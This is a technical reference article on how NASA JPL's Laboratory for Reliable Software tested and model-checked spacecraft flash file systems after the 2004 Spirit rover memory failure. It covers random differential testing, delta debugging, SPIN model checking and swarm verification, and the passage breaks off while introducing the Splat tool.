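# Testing and verifying spacecraft flash file systems at NASA JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software

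## The Spirit failure and the file system JPL needed

A file system is the software that arranges stored data into named files and directories. Spacecraft need one because they often gather data while pointing away from Earth and must store it until they can send it. In the mid-2000s the Laboratory for Reliable Software (LaRS), a research group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, began writing its own file systems for flash memory, which keeps data without power. The group tested them by running random operations and comparing the results with those of a trusted file system. It also used model checking, which systematically searches the states a program can reach for any that break a required property, and challenged other researchers to build a file system with a proof of correctness. Much of the motive for this work came from a failure on Mars in January 2004.

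The Mars rover Spirit landed on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol, it stopped sending usable data. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (2005) is the fullest account of the failure. It was written by Glenn Reeves, who led the team that wrote the rover's flight software, and Tracy Neilson, who led the work on its fault protection.

### How deleted files filled the memory

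Spirit kept its science and engineering data in a 224-megabyte flash file system. A library that came with VxWorks, the rover's commercial operating system, managed the files in the DOS format, which stores a directory as an array with one entry per file. To delete a file, the library replaced the first character of its name with a special code and left the entry in place, where a new file could reuse it.

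The trouble lay in a second copy. For speed, the library also kept a linked structure in working memory (RAM) that described every directory, and this structure had an element for each deleted entry as well as each live one. Entries that no file had ever used needed no element. So if n_d(t) is the number of files in directory d at time t, the memory the library needed grew with

Σ_d max_t n_d(t),

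the sum, over all directories, of the largest number of files each had ever held. A directory that once held a thousand files and now held ten still took up memory for a thousand. Deleting files freed space in flash and none in RAM.

Two configuration errors turned this growth into a failure. First, the library started with 256 kilobytes of private memory, but JPL's settings let it take more from the computer's free memory, 256 kilobytes at a time, with no upper limit. Free memory was normally more than four megabytes, so about sixteen such requests would exhaust it. Second, when a request could not be met, the rover's settings made the operating system's memory module silently suspend the task that had made it, instead of refusing the request and letting a single file operation fail.

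A suspended task counted as a severe error, and a health monitor in the flight software reset the computer whenever it found one. Each reset recreated the problem instead of giving the software a clean start, because on restart the software mounted the flash file system by reading every directory and rebuilding the structure in RAM, including deleted entries. That used up the free memory again, so the next attempt to create a file suspended a task and triggered another reset. The software delayed these resets in a repeating cycle of fifteen minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour to give engineers on Earth time to intervene.

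The suspended task also held the lock that keeps two tasks from altering the file system at once, and nothing released it. The task that read recorded data for transmission and the shutdown routine both waited for the lock, and the shutdown routine had no time limit on its wait. Spirit therefore stayed on at night and drained its batteries.

### Regaining control

The first reset came while Spirit was calibrating a motor in one of its spectrometers, which created many files recording the motion. The signal dropped out 14 minutes early, and the operations team blamed the weather at the ground station in Canberra. Over the next day the team received little more than brief radio tones that carried no data. Telemetry on sol 20 showed that the computer had reset many times. It had been starting from alternating copies of its software, so a corrupted program was unlikely. No recorded data had arrived,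 which suggested a fault in the flash memory or the code that used it.

Overnight the batteries ran so low that a protective circuit disconnected them, and the rover powered up only when the sun reached its panels. That morning, sol 21, the team repeatedly sent the command for "crippled mode". Hardware alone carries out this command, setting bits in a register that the flight software reads as it starts. If the bits are set, the software does not access flash and instead creates an empty file system in RAM under the same name. An empty file system needs far less memory to describe, so the software could finish starting up, and every other program ran as before. The idea for crippled mode came from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. Reeves and Neilson think JPL might well have lost Spirit without it.

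Science operations did not resume for another twelve sols. The substitute file system was a tenth the size of the real one and lost its contents whenever the power went off. The register lost its setting too, so the team had to put the rover into crippled mode again every morning. It also had to devise ways to get diagnostic data out in that mode. The team found that mounting the flash took more RAM than the rover had available, according to the mission manager, Mark Adler, quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004).

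On sol 27 the team deleted many obsolete files along with their directories, and Spirit started normally. Deleting the directories was important because it released the memory that their old entries occupied. But the failed file accesses and resets had corrupted some of the remaining data, so the engineers decided to erase all of the flash. On sol 32 they erased it a small piece at a time, checking both stored copies of the flight software after each piece in case the hardware was at fault after all. Science resumed on sol 33.

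The obsolete files dated from the software that Spirit carried at launch, and JPL had already tried to remove them. In *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (Wilson, 2004), Roger Klemm, a JPL data management engineer, says that controllers sent up a clean-up program in two parts on sol 15, but only one part arrived. They scheduled the other for sol 19. Wilson also dates the failure to sol 19, a day later than Reeves and Neilson, whose sol-by-sol chronology is the better authority.

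### Why the tests had not shown it

JPL tested the rover software extensively, including full rehearsals of operations on Mars, and never saw the failure. The rehearsals used fewer files than the rover had on its first day on the surface. They covered launch, cruise and landing but did not repeat every turn, manoeuvre and communication session of the real flight, each of which could leave files behind. They also produced less data, and less varied data, than the surface mission. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything but a rehearsal longer than 11 sols would have triggered the failure, and the three-year schedule from concept to launch had no room for one.

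Engineers later went back to the data from one rehearsal and found that free memory had been shrinking, even though the failure itself had not occurred. Nobody had looked at those figures during the test or in the review afterwards. The real rover had been sending similar figures since launch, but in a format that the usual analysis tools did not read, and only a few members of the software team knew they existed.

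Some developers knew that the library could allocate extra memory. They had chosen provisional settings and planned to measure the library's memory use during testing before fixing the final ones, but other work took priority and they never did. The library also allocated and freed memory for harmless reasons, so developers and testers got used to seeing the amount of free memory change. JPL had a rule against allocating memory after start-up, which it enforced for its own code but not for the commercial library.

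### Disagreement about the cause

Reeves and Neilson trace the root cause to the library's design and say that the two configuration errors made its effects so severe. The abstract of entry 1483 in NASA's lessons learned database, *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly (2004)* (2004), instead attributes the failure to incorrect configuration parameters in two operating system modules and mentions no design error. But the entry's recommendations, which NASA reprints in its Software Engineering Handbook, include a more robust version of the file library or a different type of file system, suggesting that the settings were not the whole problem.

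A third view, from LaRS researchers Groce, Havelund and colleagues in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* (2014), was that the failure was not strictly a bug in either the flight software or the file system. They wrote that "both behaved as described", but that limited testing had left the effects of the combination poorly understood. Klemm similarly told Wilson that the operating system was doing "exactly what we'd told it to do".

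These accounts agree on nearly all the facts and differ mostly over what counts as a fault. A fixed limit on the library's memory would have prevented the resets, but deleted files would still have used up that memory, and Spirit would probably have become unable to create files. That favours Reeves and Neilson's ordering. The LaRS description also needs qualifying, because Reeves and Neilson report that, whatever the library's documentation contained, the developers did not know how the library handled deleted files, and JPL had assigned nobody to review it.

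The repair, an update in April 2004, removed the entries of deleted files before each mount, limited how long the shutdown routine could wait, and made the rover enter crippled mode by itself after multiple resets. Reeves and Neilson call a fixed memory limit the correct implementation, but JPL left it out because nobody knew how the rest of the software would behave when the library reached the limit. Finding out would have taken a long test programme, and the rover had a short expected life.

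### The Laboratory for Reliable Software

LaRS predates the Spirit failure. JPL (2003) announced in May 2003 that Gerard Holzmann was joining the newly established laboratory from Bell Labs, where he had developed the widely used model checker SPIN. In a NASA Tech Briefs interview six years later, *Dr. Gerard Holzmann*, he said LaRS had begun "more or less as an experiment" in dealing with the software problems of increasingly complex missions. Alex Groce arrived in April 2005 from a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to his curriculum vitae, developed the random testing of mission file systems at LaRS before leaving in June 2009. The third main figure, Rajeev Joshi, had earlier published papers on concurrent programs and program checkers, which are listed in the mathematics database MaRDI's *List of research outcomes*.

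Groce and colleagues report that Spirit's failure and other, less public problems convinced JPL's flight software engineers that commercial flash file systems were a poor fit for critical missions. JPL was relying on flash more and more because it is light, uses little power and holds a lot of data. Much of that data is irreplaceable, such as measurements from a landing. LaRS took on writing a replacement. Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, in *New Challenges in Model Checking* (2008), add that the file system software on earlier missions came from products for cameras and home computers and was not designed to survive sudden reboots and failing hardware in space. They found this hard to accept, since engineers understand the requirements for a file system better than those for almost any other spacecraft module.

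### What flash memory demands

A flash file system has to work around physical limits on how the device writes and erases data. The NAND flash that LaRS worked with is written one page at a time but erased one block at a time, where a block is a group of pages. Holzmann and colleagues describe a typical card with 4,096 bytes per page, 32 pages per block, 1,024 blocks per bank and two banks, for a total of 256 megabytes. Erasing a block sets all its bits to one, and writing can only change ones to zeros. A program must therefore erase the whole block, including the 31 other pages, before it can change a page it has already written.

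File systems avoid this by writing the new version of a page elsewhere and treating the old one as obsolete. As obsolete pages accumulate, the file system occasionally has to reclaim a block by copying any pages still in use to another block and erasing the first. Each block can be erased only a limited number of times, for example 100,000, and becomes less reliable with use, so the file system must spread erasures evenly across blocks, which is called wear-levelling.

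So no data can have a fixed place. Even a file that never changes has to move occasionally, or its block would stay relatively unworn while the others wore out. The file system's own records of where everything is have to move too. After a restart, the software has to find those records without knowing in advance where they are, then use them to work out where the files are. Spirit repeatedly ran out of memory at this stage, so LaRS's second requirement was that the new file system work within a fixed amount of memory. The group's coding rules banned dynamic memory allocation (claiming memory while a program runs) and required every loop to have a limit that tools could check.

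A flash file system must also handle reads, writes and erasures that fail, either temporarily or permanently. When a block can no longer be written or erased reliably, the file system must mark it as bad and stop using it for new data, although correctly written pages in it may remain readable. JPL's *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now* reports that Opportunity, Spirit's twin, later had to stop using its flash after persistent resets and data losses that reformatting had not cured. *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* reports that uncorrectable flash errors on the later Curiosity rover, six months after landing, left the main computer unable to turn off for its normal recharge, and controllers switched to the backup.

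Radiation can cause errors that are harder to notice. File systems commonly store a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and recompute it on reading to detect damage. If a charged particle flips a bit in the page address register during a read, the device returns the wrong page, but the checksum is correct because that page is intact. The same flip during a write puts good data in the wrong place, again with no sign of an error unless the designers have taken special precautions.

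The last major requirement concerns resets, which can happen at any moment on a spacecraft. Moving a file from one directory to another may take several page writes. If power fails after the first, the file could end up in both directories or in neither. Holzmann and colleagues required that, with very few exceptions, every operation be atomic, meaning that after an interruption it has either taken full effect or left no visible trace. The design must ensure this even while blocks are wearing out and going bad, and while the file system is moving old data to make room for new.

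## Random operations compared with a trusted file system

LaRS started testing its flash file system as soon as a minimal version ran. The researchers specialised in model checking and meant random testing as a stopgap while they prepared something more rigorous. They expected it to catch simple mistakes, such as wrong error codes, and miss subtle ones, but it caught dozens of subtle ones too. *Randomized Differential Testing as a Prelude to Formal Verification* (Groce, Holzmann and Joshi, 2007) describes the method and its results.

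Random operations are much easier to generate than to check, because a file system can lose data without crashing and nobody can check billions of results by hand. Testers call whatever decides whether a result is correct a test oracle. McKeeman (1998) described one for C compilers in *Differential Testing for Software*. It gives the same randomly generated program to several compilers and treats any difference in their results as a possible error. Groce and colleagues credit McKeeman with this idea, known as differential testing, and applied it to file systems.

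The method suits file systems because many follow POSIX, the standard that defines operations such as open, write, rename and unlink (delete) and their error codes. LaRS could therefore use a mature file system as the reference. It used the Solaris and Cygwin file systems and two from Linux, ext3 and tmpfs. Most tests used tmpfs, which was the fastest.

### The test loop

Each test began with an empty flash device and repeated these steps until it found an error or reached a set length:

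1. Sometimes set up a fault, such as a failed write or a reset, in the simulated hardware.
2. Choose a random POSIX operation and its parameters.
3. Run it on the flash file system.
4. Check whether a fault occurred and deal with the consequences, for example by mounting the file system again after a reset.
5. Run the same operation on the reference system, unless the fault kept it from taking effect.
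6. Compare the return values and error codes.
7. Compare the two file systems and check invariants, properties that must always hold, such as that no directory contains itself.

The invariant checks often revealed an error many steps before it would have caused a visible difference.

At first the comparison produced false alarms, because POSIX sometimes allows more than one error code for the same mistake. Resolving these took most of the first week. After that, most of the work on the test program dealt with hardware faults. These affected only the flash file system, so its behavior could legitimately differ from the reference.

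### Simulating the hardware and its faults

The tests ran on desktop computers. LaRS replaced the flash hardware with a simulator that offered the same functions as the real driver. The simulator could imitate a device of any size and produce faults on demand. The test program set a countdown to make the nth write or erasure fail. Another countdown triggered read faults, in which a write appeared to succeed but the data was missing when the file system later read the page. The file system could use a verified write for critical data, which read the page back immediately.

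To imitate a reset, the simulator started rejecting all writes and erasures. The file system kept running until its current operation returned, and then the test program cleared the file system's working memory and restarted it. LaRS let the operation finish instead of cutting it off at once, which showed whether the code behaved sensibly when the hardware failed completely and gave the test program return values it needed.

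### Choosing the operations

Purely random file names would waste most of a test on files that do not exist. The test program therefore recorded every path where it had successfully created a file or directory, and usually picked from that history, sometimes adding one random component. In an example from the later overview by Groce and colleagues, if the history holds /, /a and /b, the program may also try /c or /a/b, but not /a/b/c, because no correct file system would create a file in a directory that has never existed. The program kept deleted paths in the history because file systems quite often bring deleted files back by mistake. Occasionally it generated a whole path without using the history, in case the file system accepted one that it should have rejected.

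LaRS used four configurations with different mixtures of operations and faults. Groce and colleagues call the exact probabilities an educated guess, which they adjusted as results came in. They lacked the computing power to search for the best values.

### When a reset interrupts an operation

Comparing the full contents of both file systems after every operation would have been too slow, so the test program computed a hash of the directory structure, file names and file sizes. A hash is a short number that stands for a larger body of data. This one takes few resources to keep, and the test program can compare hashes from before and after an operation to check whether it changed the structure, names or sizes. The hash does not cover file contents, so it cannot reveal a file of the right length with the wrong data in it.

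A published trace shows how this helps with resets. The test program schedules a reset for the next write to flash. The next two operations, a rename and a read, both fail because they refer to things that do not exist. The test program then makes a call to create the file /delta/gamma/delta. The file system tries to write page 7 in block 1, but the simulated reset stops the write and prevents any further changes to the flash. When the call returns, the test program ignores its result, turns off the reset, remounts the file system and computes a new hash.

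Creating a file should be atomic, so an interrupted creation has two acceptable outcomes. If the new hash H′ equals the old hash H, the creation had no effect, and the test program moves on without changing the reference system. If H′ differs from H, the test program treats the creation as complete, creates the file on the reference system too, and compares the two systems as usual. If the interrupted operation left something half-done, such as a file in the wrong directory, the flash file system matches neither the old state nor the correct new one, and the test fails.

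LaRS did not require interrupted writes to be atomic, because a write that covers several pages may legitimately stop after some of them. The hash is also little help in checking these writes, since overwriting part of a file changes neither its name nor its size. After an interrupted write, the test program writes exactly as many bytes to the reference system as the flash file system reported writing.

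Read errors are harder to handle. If the flash accepts a page and then loses it, the file system cannot return the data, but the reference system still can. In tests with read errors, LaRS therefore stopped requiring file contents to match. It still required directories to match, because the file system could use verified writes to make sure it had stored them. Bad blocks caused less trouble, since the file system should normally hide them. It may report an error only if it meets too many bad blocks in one operation or runs out of space, so the test program kept a cautious estimate of how many pages the bad blocks had made unusable.

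### Designing the file system for testing

LaRS also designed the file system to make errors easier to detect. The programmers filled the code with assertions, which stop a test as soon as a condition that should always be true is false. Without assertions, an error can disappear before anyone sees it, for instance if the next random operation reformats the flash.

They also made sure that the file system could run on very small devices. Most tests used 6 blocks of 4 pages, each page holding 168 bytes of data. The device therefore had 24 pages, while the flight hardware had 65,536 (2,048 blocks of 32). On such a small device the file system soon has to reclaim blocks and deal with low space, and even a short test with few faults can combine these conditions in awkward ways. A random test would rarely fill a large device, because it deletes files as well as creating them. Devices smaller than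 this ran out of space after a few operations, and tests on larger ones exposed fewer errors.

This approach assumes that code that works on a small device above some minimum size will work on all larger ones. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually but not always true, and LaRS also tested realistic sizes. Some commercial file systems can't be tested this way because they fail to run on unrealistically small hardware, as the group had learned from one used on an earlier JPL mission.

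In a few cases, LaRS chose how the file system would behave in order to make it easier to test. For example, a reset during a rename can leave the file listed twice. Among competing designs for handling this, LaRS preferred those that let the test program predict whether the interrupted rename would take effect, although correct operation did not strictly require this predictability.

### Reducing hundreds of failures to a few

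In the early weeks, a day of testing could produce hundreds or thousands of failures. Most were repeats of a few errors, hidden among irrelevant operations. Between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. on 22 February 2006, the test program produced 610 failing tests. They averaged 520 steps, and the longest had 1,011.

LaRS shortened each failing test with delta debugging, a technique that Zeller and Hildebrandt published in 2002. A program repeatedly removes some of the operations, reruns the test and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. It stops when removing any single operation would make the test pass. Delta debugging cut the average length of the 610 tests to 39 steps. The researchers then grouped the shortened tests by hand, putting together those that failed at similar operations or assertions, and sent the developer only 17 representative tests, which averaged 30 steps. After each round of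 fixes, the researchers reran the original and shortened tests. They repeated this until every test passed.

A long test that exposed a complicated error often contained a simple error too, and delta debugging could discard the complicated one while shortening the test. LaRS therefore required the shortened test to fail on the same operation as the original. If the original ended in an assertion failure, the shortened test had to as well.

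### The first 25 weeks

Groce and colleagues sort the errors they found into three classes. Wrong POSIX error codes appeared mostly in the first week and were quick to fix. Mishandled hardware faults made up most of the errors between week 4, when LaRS introduced bad blocks, and week 13. Usually the file system had lost track of which blocks were bad, and either tried to write to a bad one or failed to use a good one. The reference system has no list of bad blocks to compare, so LaRS needed a separate check for these errors. The number of errors found rose sharply when LaRS tightened that check in week 7.

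The most serious errors, which damaged stored data or stopped the file system from working, turned up throughout the period. Some destroyed the whole file system, and others wiped the contents of a file unrelated to the operation in progress. Almost all required a reset at exactly the wrong moment and a particular arrangement of data on the flash. Groce and colleagues count over 100 such faults. They accept that ordinary testing or design review would have caught some, but believe that many would have reached the delivered software. Nobody ran that comparison, but their belief is plausible because JPL's usual tests followed hand-written scenarios on scarce flight hardware.

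LaRS reused the test program for RAMFS, its file system held in working memory. RAMFS had to survive a restart that leaves most of memory intact. It stores data with ordinary C assignments and memory copies, so there was no hardware driver to replace with a simulator. Instead, LaRS used a tool to add a check to every access to global memory, so that a simulated reset could occur at any of them and corrupt the last value written. One such reset, at a particular byte in the middle of a copy, left a file with the wrong name, and the checksum that should have exposed the damage happened to match.

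A flight project then asked LaRS to test a flash file system from an outside contractor. The group had no source code, design or requirements for it, and its interface did not follow POSIX. Differential testing still found important problems, because it requires only a program that can be run. The test program could turn each failure into a stand-alone C program for the contractor. According to the later overview by Groce and colleagues, this also made them more confident that the test program itself had not caused the failure.

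LaRS measured statement coverage, the share of program statements that its 255 regression tests executed at least once. Coverage ranged from 62.60% in a source file of extra functions that no mission required to 89.06% in the file that manipulates pages on the flash. The researchers reviewed every statement the tests had missed. The low figures did not worry them because all the missed statements were either simple parameter checks or code for situations that should never occur. Even high coverage would have offered little reassurance, because the serious errors depended on when a reset came and what was on the flash, and a statement can run thousands of times without the combination that causes an error occurring.

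### What 3.5 billion operations can show

The longest run of tests without a failure reached 3.5 billion operations. Groce and colleagues estimate that a mission would perform at most 50 million operations a year, with far fewer faults, so the run contained as many operations as 70 years of use at that rate.

The following estimate is this reference's own. Suppose that every operation had the same small probability p of failing, independently of all the others. The chance of n operations in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

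p ≈ 3/n = 3/(3.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is less than one failure in a billion operations, which would make the chance of any failure in a mission year about 4% or less.

But the operations are not independent, as LaRS's own tests show. In 2008 Andrews, Groce and colleagues, in *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness*, reported running about 25 billion operations on nine dated versions of the file system. They wanted to know how long a test should continue before starting again from the initial state. If a budget of B operations pays for tests of k operations each, the expected number of failing tests is about

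(B/k) × P(k),

where P(k) is the probability that a test of length k fails. With independent operations and a small p, P(k) would be close to kp as long as kp was also small. The total would then be about Bp for any k, and test length would hardly matter.

The later overview by Groce and colleagues reports that changing the maximum test length often changed the number of failures per operation by one or two orders of magnitude. For the version of 19 January 2006, tests of 1,000 operations found failures over a hundred times less often than tests of the best length. Andrews and colleagues believe that one fault in that version was likely to appear just after initialisation and could not appear later, so the way to find it was to restart often. Other errors appear only after enough operations have accumulated. In one of their toy examples, each operation adds one or two items to one of ten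 buffers, chosen at random, and one buffer overflows at ten items. Very short tests cannot fail, and tests of 92 operations work best.

Some of the effect came from the test program, which made hardware faults rarer in longer tests to keep the expected number of faults per test constant. This does not make the 4% figure more reliable, because it means the chance of failure also depended on the test settings.

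LaRS normally used tests of 1,000 operations. If it did so here, the 3.5 billion operations were about 3.5 million short tests, each starting from an empty device. Such tests are good evidence about the first 1,000 operations under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about the ten-millionth operation on a spacecraft that has not reformatted its flash. Spirit failed after this kind of long use, when old directory entries had accumulated. Tiny test devices partly compensate by causing shortages early, but the tests could still miss an error that depends on a long history. Wang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Testing Storage-System Correctness*, describe the same gap in storage testing generally. Few tools target errors that appear only after long use, and long workloads reach them only by chance.

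Random testing can also miss very rare errors. A million tests a night will probably expose a one-in-a-million error within a few nights, but a one-in-a-billion error could go undetected for years. LaRS later made model checking with SPIN its main method.

### Later work on file systems

Holzmann also helped develop Metis, a more recent tool that combines differential testing with SPIN. In *Metis*, Liu, Adkar and colleagues (2024) compare each file system with RefFS, a reference system they wrote for the purpose. They first ran over 3 billion operations on RefFS and the Linux file system ext4 without finding a difference. They then used RefFS to find 12 potential bugs in five other file systems. One had been in JFFS2, a Linux flash file system, for 16 years. If a program shortened a file and then wrote beyond its new end, the file could have the wrong contents after a remount.

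*DIFFuzzer* (Kovalevsky, Kechin and Itsykson, 2025) uses code coverage to guide its tests. It records which parts of the file system's code each test reaches, then makes small changes to the tests that reached new parts. With ext4 as the reference, it found three errors in LittleFS, a small flash file system, in under 1,000 tests. In one, a program that renamed an open file and then wrote to it lost the data without an error message. DIFFuzzer also found errors in a proprietary file system, but about 10 million tests comparing ext4 with Btrfs and BcacheFS found none. Neither DIFFuzzer nor Metis simulates resets, which exposed many of the worst faults at JPL.

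Differential testing also needs a suitable reference to compare with, and *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) identifies the lack of one as the main obstacle to using it on operating system kernels. *Themis* (Son, 2026) avoids the need for a separate reference by running the same file system twice under different conditions and comparing the outcomes. It can do this because it controls the whole machine from beneath the operating system, which lets it save and restore the complete state of memory and disk. Because both runs use the same code, the comparison can reveal only errors that depend on whatever the tester changes.

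Son changed the clock and found that one variant of the Linux file system ext2 replaces any date after January 2038 with the latest date it can store. This is a known kind of defect, and Themis has not yet found a new one. Metis would have missed the date defect because, like the JPL hash, it ignores timestamps when it compares file systems.

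## Model checking the flight code with SPIN

When a model checker reaches an awkward state, it can save that state and return to it to try the other continuations, whereas a random test tries only one. LaRS used SPIN, Holzmann's model checker, for all its testing of the file systems it wrote for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012.

The group first tried tools that analyse a program without running it, using them on a 50-line function that removes surplus slashes and dots from path names. BLAST and MAGIC, which build a simplified model of the code, produced no conclusive result. CBMC, which turns all runs up to a fixed length into one logical formula, verified the function for path names of up to six characters, but was still running after 24 hours on longer ones. Members of the group had helped to build such tools, so inexperience doesn't explain these results. The later overview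 by Groce and colleagues suggests that the tools handled complex data structures poorly, and file systems use these heavily.

LaRS instead used model-driven verification, in which the model checker runs the real C code. SPIN checked the same function for much longer path names once the researchers had limited the input to the special characters and one ordinary character.

### How SPIN runs and backtracks a C program

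The tester writes a harness in PROMELA, SPIN's language, which can include C code. The harness lists the operations that may come next, the values their parameters may take, and the areas of memory that hold the C program's state. SPIN uses the harness to generate a model checker that calls the file system directly.

Groce and Joshi (2008), in *Random Testing and Model Checking*, print a simplified version of the code that tests unlink, the operation that deletes a file. It compares NVFS, the LaRS flash file system, with a reference system:

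1. SPIN picks a path from a fixed list.
2. The harness opens NVFS's memory for access, calls unlink, records the return value and error code, and closes the memory again.
3. If a simulated reset occurred during the call, the harness restarts NVFS and mounts it again.
4. If NVFS reported a full device, the harness runs a separate check on space. If a reset made the call fail, it skips the reference system. Otherwise it makes the same call there.
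5. When both systems have run the call, the harness compares the return values and error codes, and any difference stops the search.

SPIN then looks up the resulting state in its table of visited states. If the state is new, SPIN continues from it with another operation. If the state is already in the table, or the run has reached its maximum length, SPIN copies the saved memory back, which returns both file systems to their state before the unlink. It then picks a different path. Once it has tried every path, it goes back another step and changes the previous operation.

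Suppose it takes 40 operations to produce a nearly full device with two bad blocks. A random tester might need thousands of tests to reach that state again. SPIN can try every listed operation from that state.

If the harness omits any memory that the program changes, backtracking leaves the program with a mix of old and new data. LaRS used CIL, a tool that rewrites C programs, to automatically insert checks for such omissions into the file system code, along with the simulated resets. This automation saved so much debugging that LaRS eventually found it more convenient to use model checking alone than to maintain a random tester as well.

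### Replacing Linux as the reference

SPIN has to restore the reference system together with NVFS. If it undid a deletion only in NVFS, the file would exist in only one system, and the next comparison would report a false error. But a Linux file system keeps part of its state in the operating system kernel, where a test program can't easily save or restore it. LaRS therefore replaced the Linux file system with its own in-memory one, RAMFS.

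Comparing NVFS with RAMFS was also stricter than the earlier comparison with Linux. JPL had altered POSIX to suit spacecraft, so the older test program had to translate calls and error codes for Linux. NVFS and RAMFS had to present identical interfaces, so any difference between them meant an error in one of them.

However, RAMFS was a less proven reference than Linux. It had far fewer users, and the same group wrote both RAMFS and NVFS, so the same mistake could be in both. LaRS had already tested RAMFS against Linux, and it also compared NVFS with another in-memory file system that JPL had developed independently. In *Putting Flight Software Through the Paces with Testing, Model Checking, and Constraint-Solving*, Groce, Holzmann and colleagues acknowledge that using separately written versions of a program to check one another has known problems. They judged that the power and simplicity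 of model checking outweighed them.

### One harness for both methods

Building a random tester and a model checker for the same file system took almost twice as much work as building just one of them. Groce and Joshi avoided the duplicate work by sending every choice in the harness through one piece of code, called pick.

For model checking, pick lets SPIN choose any value in a range, and SPIN backtracks until it has tried them all. For random testing, SPIN makes one choice at the start, the seed of a random number generator that supplies all later values. When SPIN backtracks, it can change only the seed, so it begins a new random test. This requires no changes to SPIN. The harness had about 2,700 lines, compared with about 5,000 for the older random tester.

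A tester can also mix the methods, for instance by choosing operations at random and then trying a reset at every possible point among them. Groce and Joshi show the benefit with a toy program whose error depends on a yes-or-no choice followed by several numbers between 0 and 1,000. SPIN tries every value of the last number before it changes the one before. It went through 10,628,619 choices before finding the error, while the mixed version needed 13. Testers who use model checking therefore try to keep the range of each choice small.

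### A search too large to finish

NVFS has about 8,000 lines of C. LaRS reduced the simulated flash to 8 blocks of 4 pages, with 112 bytes of data per page, and still could not search every state. Groce and Joshi estimated that there were at least 5 × 10¹⁰ states. The later overview by Groce and colleagues gives more than 10¹², after week-long runs on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Both figures are lower limits, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the file system had grown.

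The true number of states is even larger, because LaRS set up SPIN to treat many different states as the same. An abstraction function reduces each full state to a summary, and SPIN counts a state as visited if its summary matches that of an earlier state. One of LaRS's abstractions recorded whether each block was in use, free or dead, and how many of its pages held live or outdated data.

This is safe only if states with the same summary have matching futures. Let T(c, c′) mean that the system can go from c to c′ in one step. An abstraction is sound if, for all states c₁ and c₂,

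a(c₁) = a(c₂) ⇒ ∀c₃ [T(c₁, c₃) ⇒ ∃c₄ (T(c₂, c₄) ∧ a(c₃) = a(c₄))].

In words, any summary that can follow c₁ can also follow c₂. An abstraction that breaks this rule is unsound.

An example with four states shows the danger. Suppose c₁ and c₂ have the same summary, but c₁ leads only to c₃ and c₂ leads only to c₄, and the summaries of c₃ and c₄ differ. SPIN reaches c₁ first and continues to c₃. When it later reaches c₂, it finds the summary already in its table and backtracks. If there is no other route to c₄, SPIN never visits it and misses any error there, even if the search runs to the end.

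On a flash device, states c₁ and c₂ might have the same number of outdated pages but different old data in them. That data can still matter because it stays on the device until the file system erases the block. Groce and colleagues found that sound abstractions either left far too many states or were irrelevant to the properties they cared about. For example, giving every state the same summary is sound, but SPIN would then stop almost at once. LaRS therefore used unsound abstractions to steer the search and measure its coverage, giving up the guarantee that a finished search would have provided.

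### Comparing model checking with random testing

Model checking may not be better than random testing when neither can visit every state. To compare them, Groce and Joshi built two versions of their common harness that differed only in pick. They ran each for 5 minutes, then 10, and so on up to 180. Each random test made 1,000 random choices, sometimes several for a single operation, and the model checker searched to a depth of 2,000 of its internal states. In three hours, random testing completed 375,512 tests and the model checker stored 184 million states, less than 0.4% of even the lower estimate.

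In the code for NVFS's public interface, model checking and random testing eventually executed the same share of statements, probably all that the harness could reach. In the file that manages how files and directories are stored on flash, the model checker executed more of the statements at every time limit except 50 and 55 minutes, and random testing was still behind after three hours. Much of this code runs only when the flash is in a particular condition, which a random test may never produce.

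The researchers also counted how many different summaries of the flash each method reached. With the block summaries, random testing was ahead for about the first 50 minutes, and the model checker was ahead after that. Some of the summaries the model checker reached required resets at very precise moments. For a finer summary based on the types of pages on the flash, the later overview reports that model checking reached 100% of the states known to be reachable, while random testing never passed 65%, even after three hours.

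According to the overview, random testing initially covered more statements in the low-level file, and model checking overtook it at about 50 minutes. Groce and Joshi report that pattern for the block summaries instead, and their account is more detailed and probably correct. Either way, model checking had the advantage once testing lasted more than about an hour.

The 100% figure needs careful interpretation because it counts only states that LaRS knew to be reachable, and LaRS found these mainly through model checking. But runs lasting several days reached no others, and the design suggested that the remaining states should be impossible.

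Groce and Joshi warn against generalising from one program. They had also designed the harness for model checking, with few options for each choice, and the random tests did not use the history of successful paths that had made LaRS's earlier tests efficient. When they raised the number of possible read and write sizes from 5 to over 300, random testing did slightly better on some files but still generally fell behind over time.

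They measured coverage because the time a model checker takes to find an error depends heavily on the order of its search. But coverage is only a proxy for errors found, and the evidence about errors is weaker. When LaRS first applied SPIN to NVDS, its low-level flash storage module, SPIN found only one interesting error that random testing had missed, a complicated problem with the use of space.

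### Many short searches

One long search can spend hours in an unpromising region because of an early choice. Holzmann, Joshi and Groce developed swarm verification to avoid this. It runs many short, independent searches that differ in the order of their choices, their maximum depth and their search strategy. The later overview reports that a swarm often took seconds to find an error that had taken a single search many hours.

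Ten minutes of swarm verification on six processor cores covered more than twice as many program paths as 12 hours of a single search. A path is one sequence of branches through the code. In ten minutes under the swarm, model checking explored 240,166 different paths and random testing explored 43,128. The swarm thus removed the early advantage that random testing had shown over a single search. The swarm's searches don't need to communicate with each other, so a tester can easily add more computers.

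Swarm testing is related to swarm verification but applies to random tests. Before each test, it randomly chooses which operations to include. Leaving some out can help because operations interfere with one another. Frequent calls to close a file, for example, make long series of writes rare. Swarm testing worked very well on compilers and also helped with an open-source flash file system. LaRS stayed with swarm verification for Curiosity, partly because swarm testing's gains were smaller for file systems than for compilers.

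### An error that both methods missed

LaRS also tried Splat, a tool that combines testing with a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Splat runs the code on some input and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses one condition and uses the solver to look for an input that takes the other branch. Repeating this can in principle cover every path.

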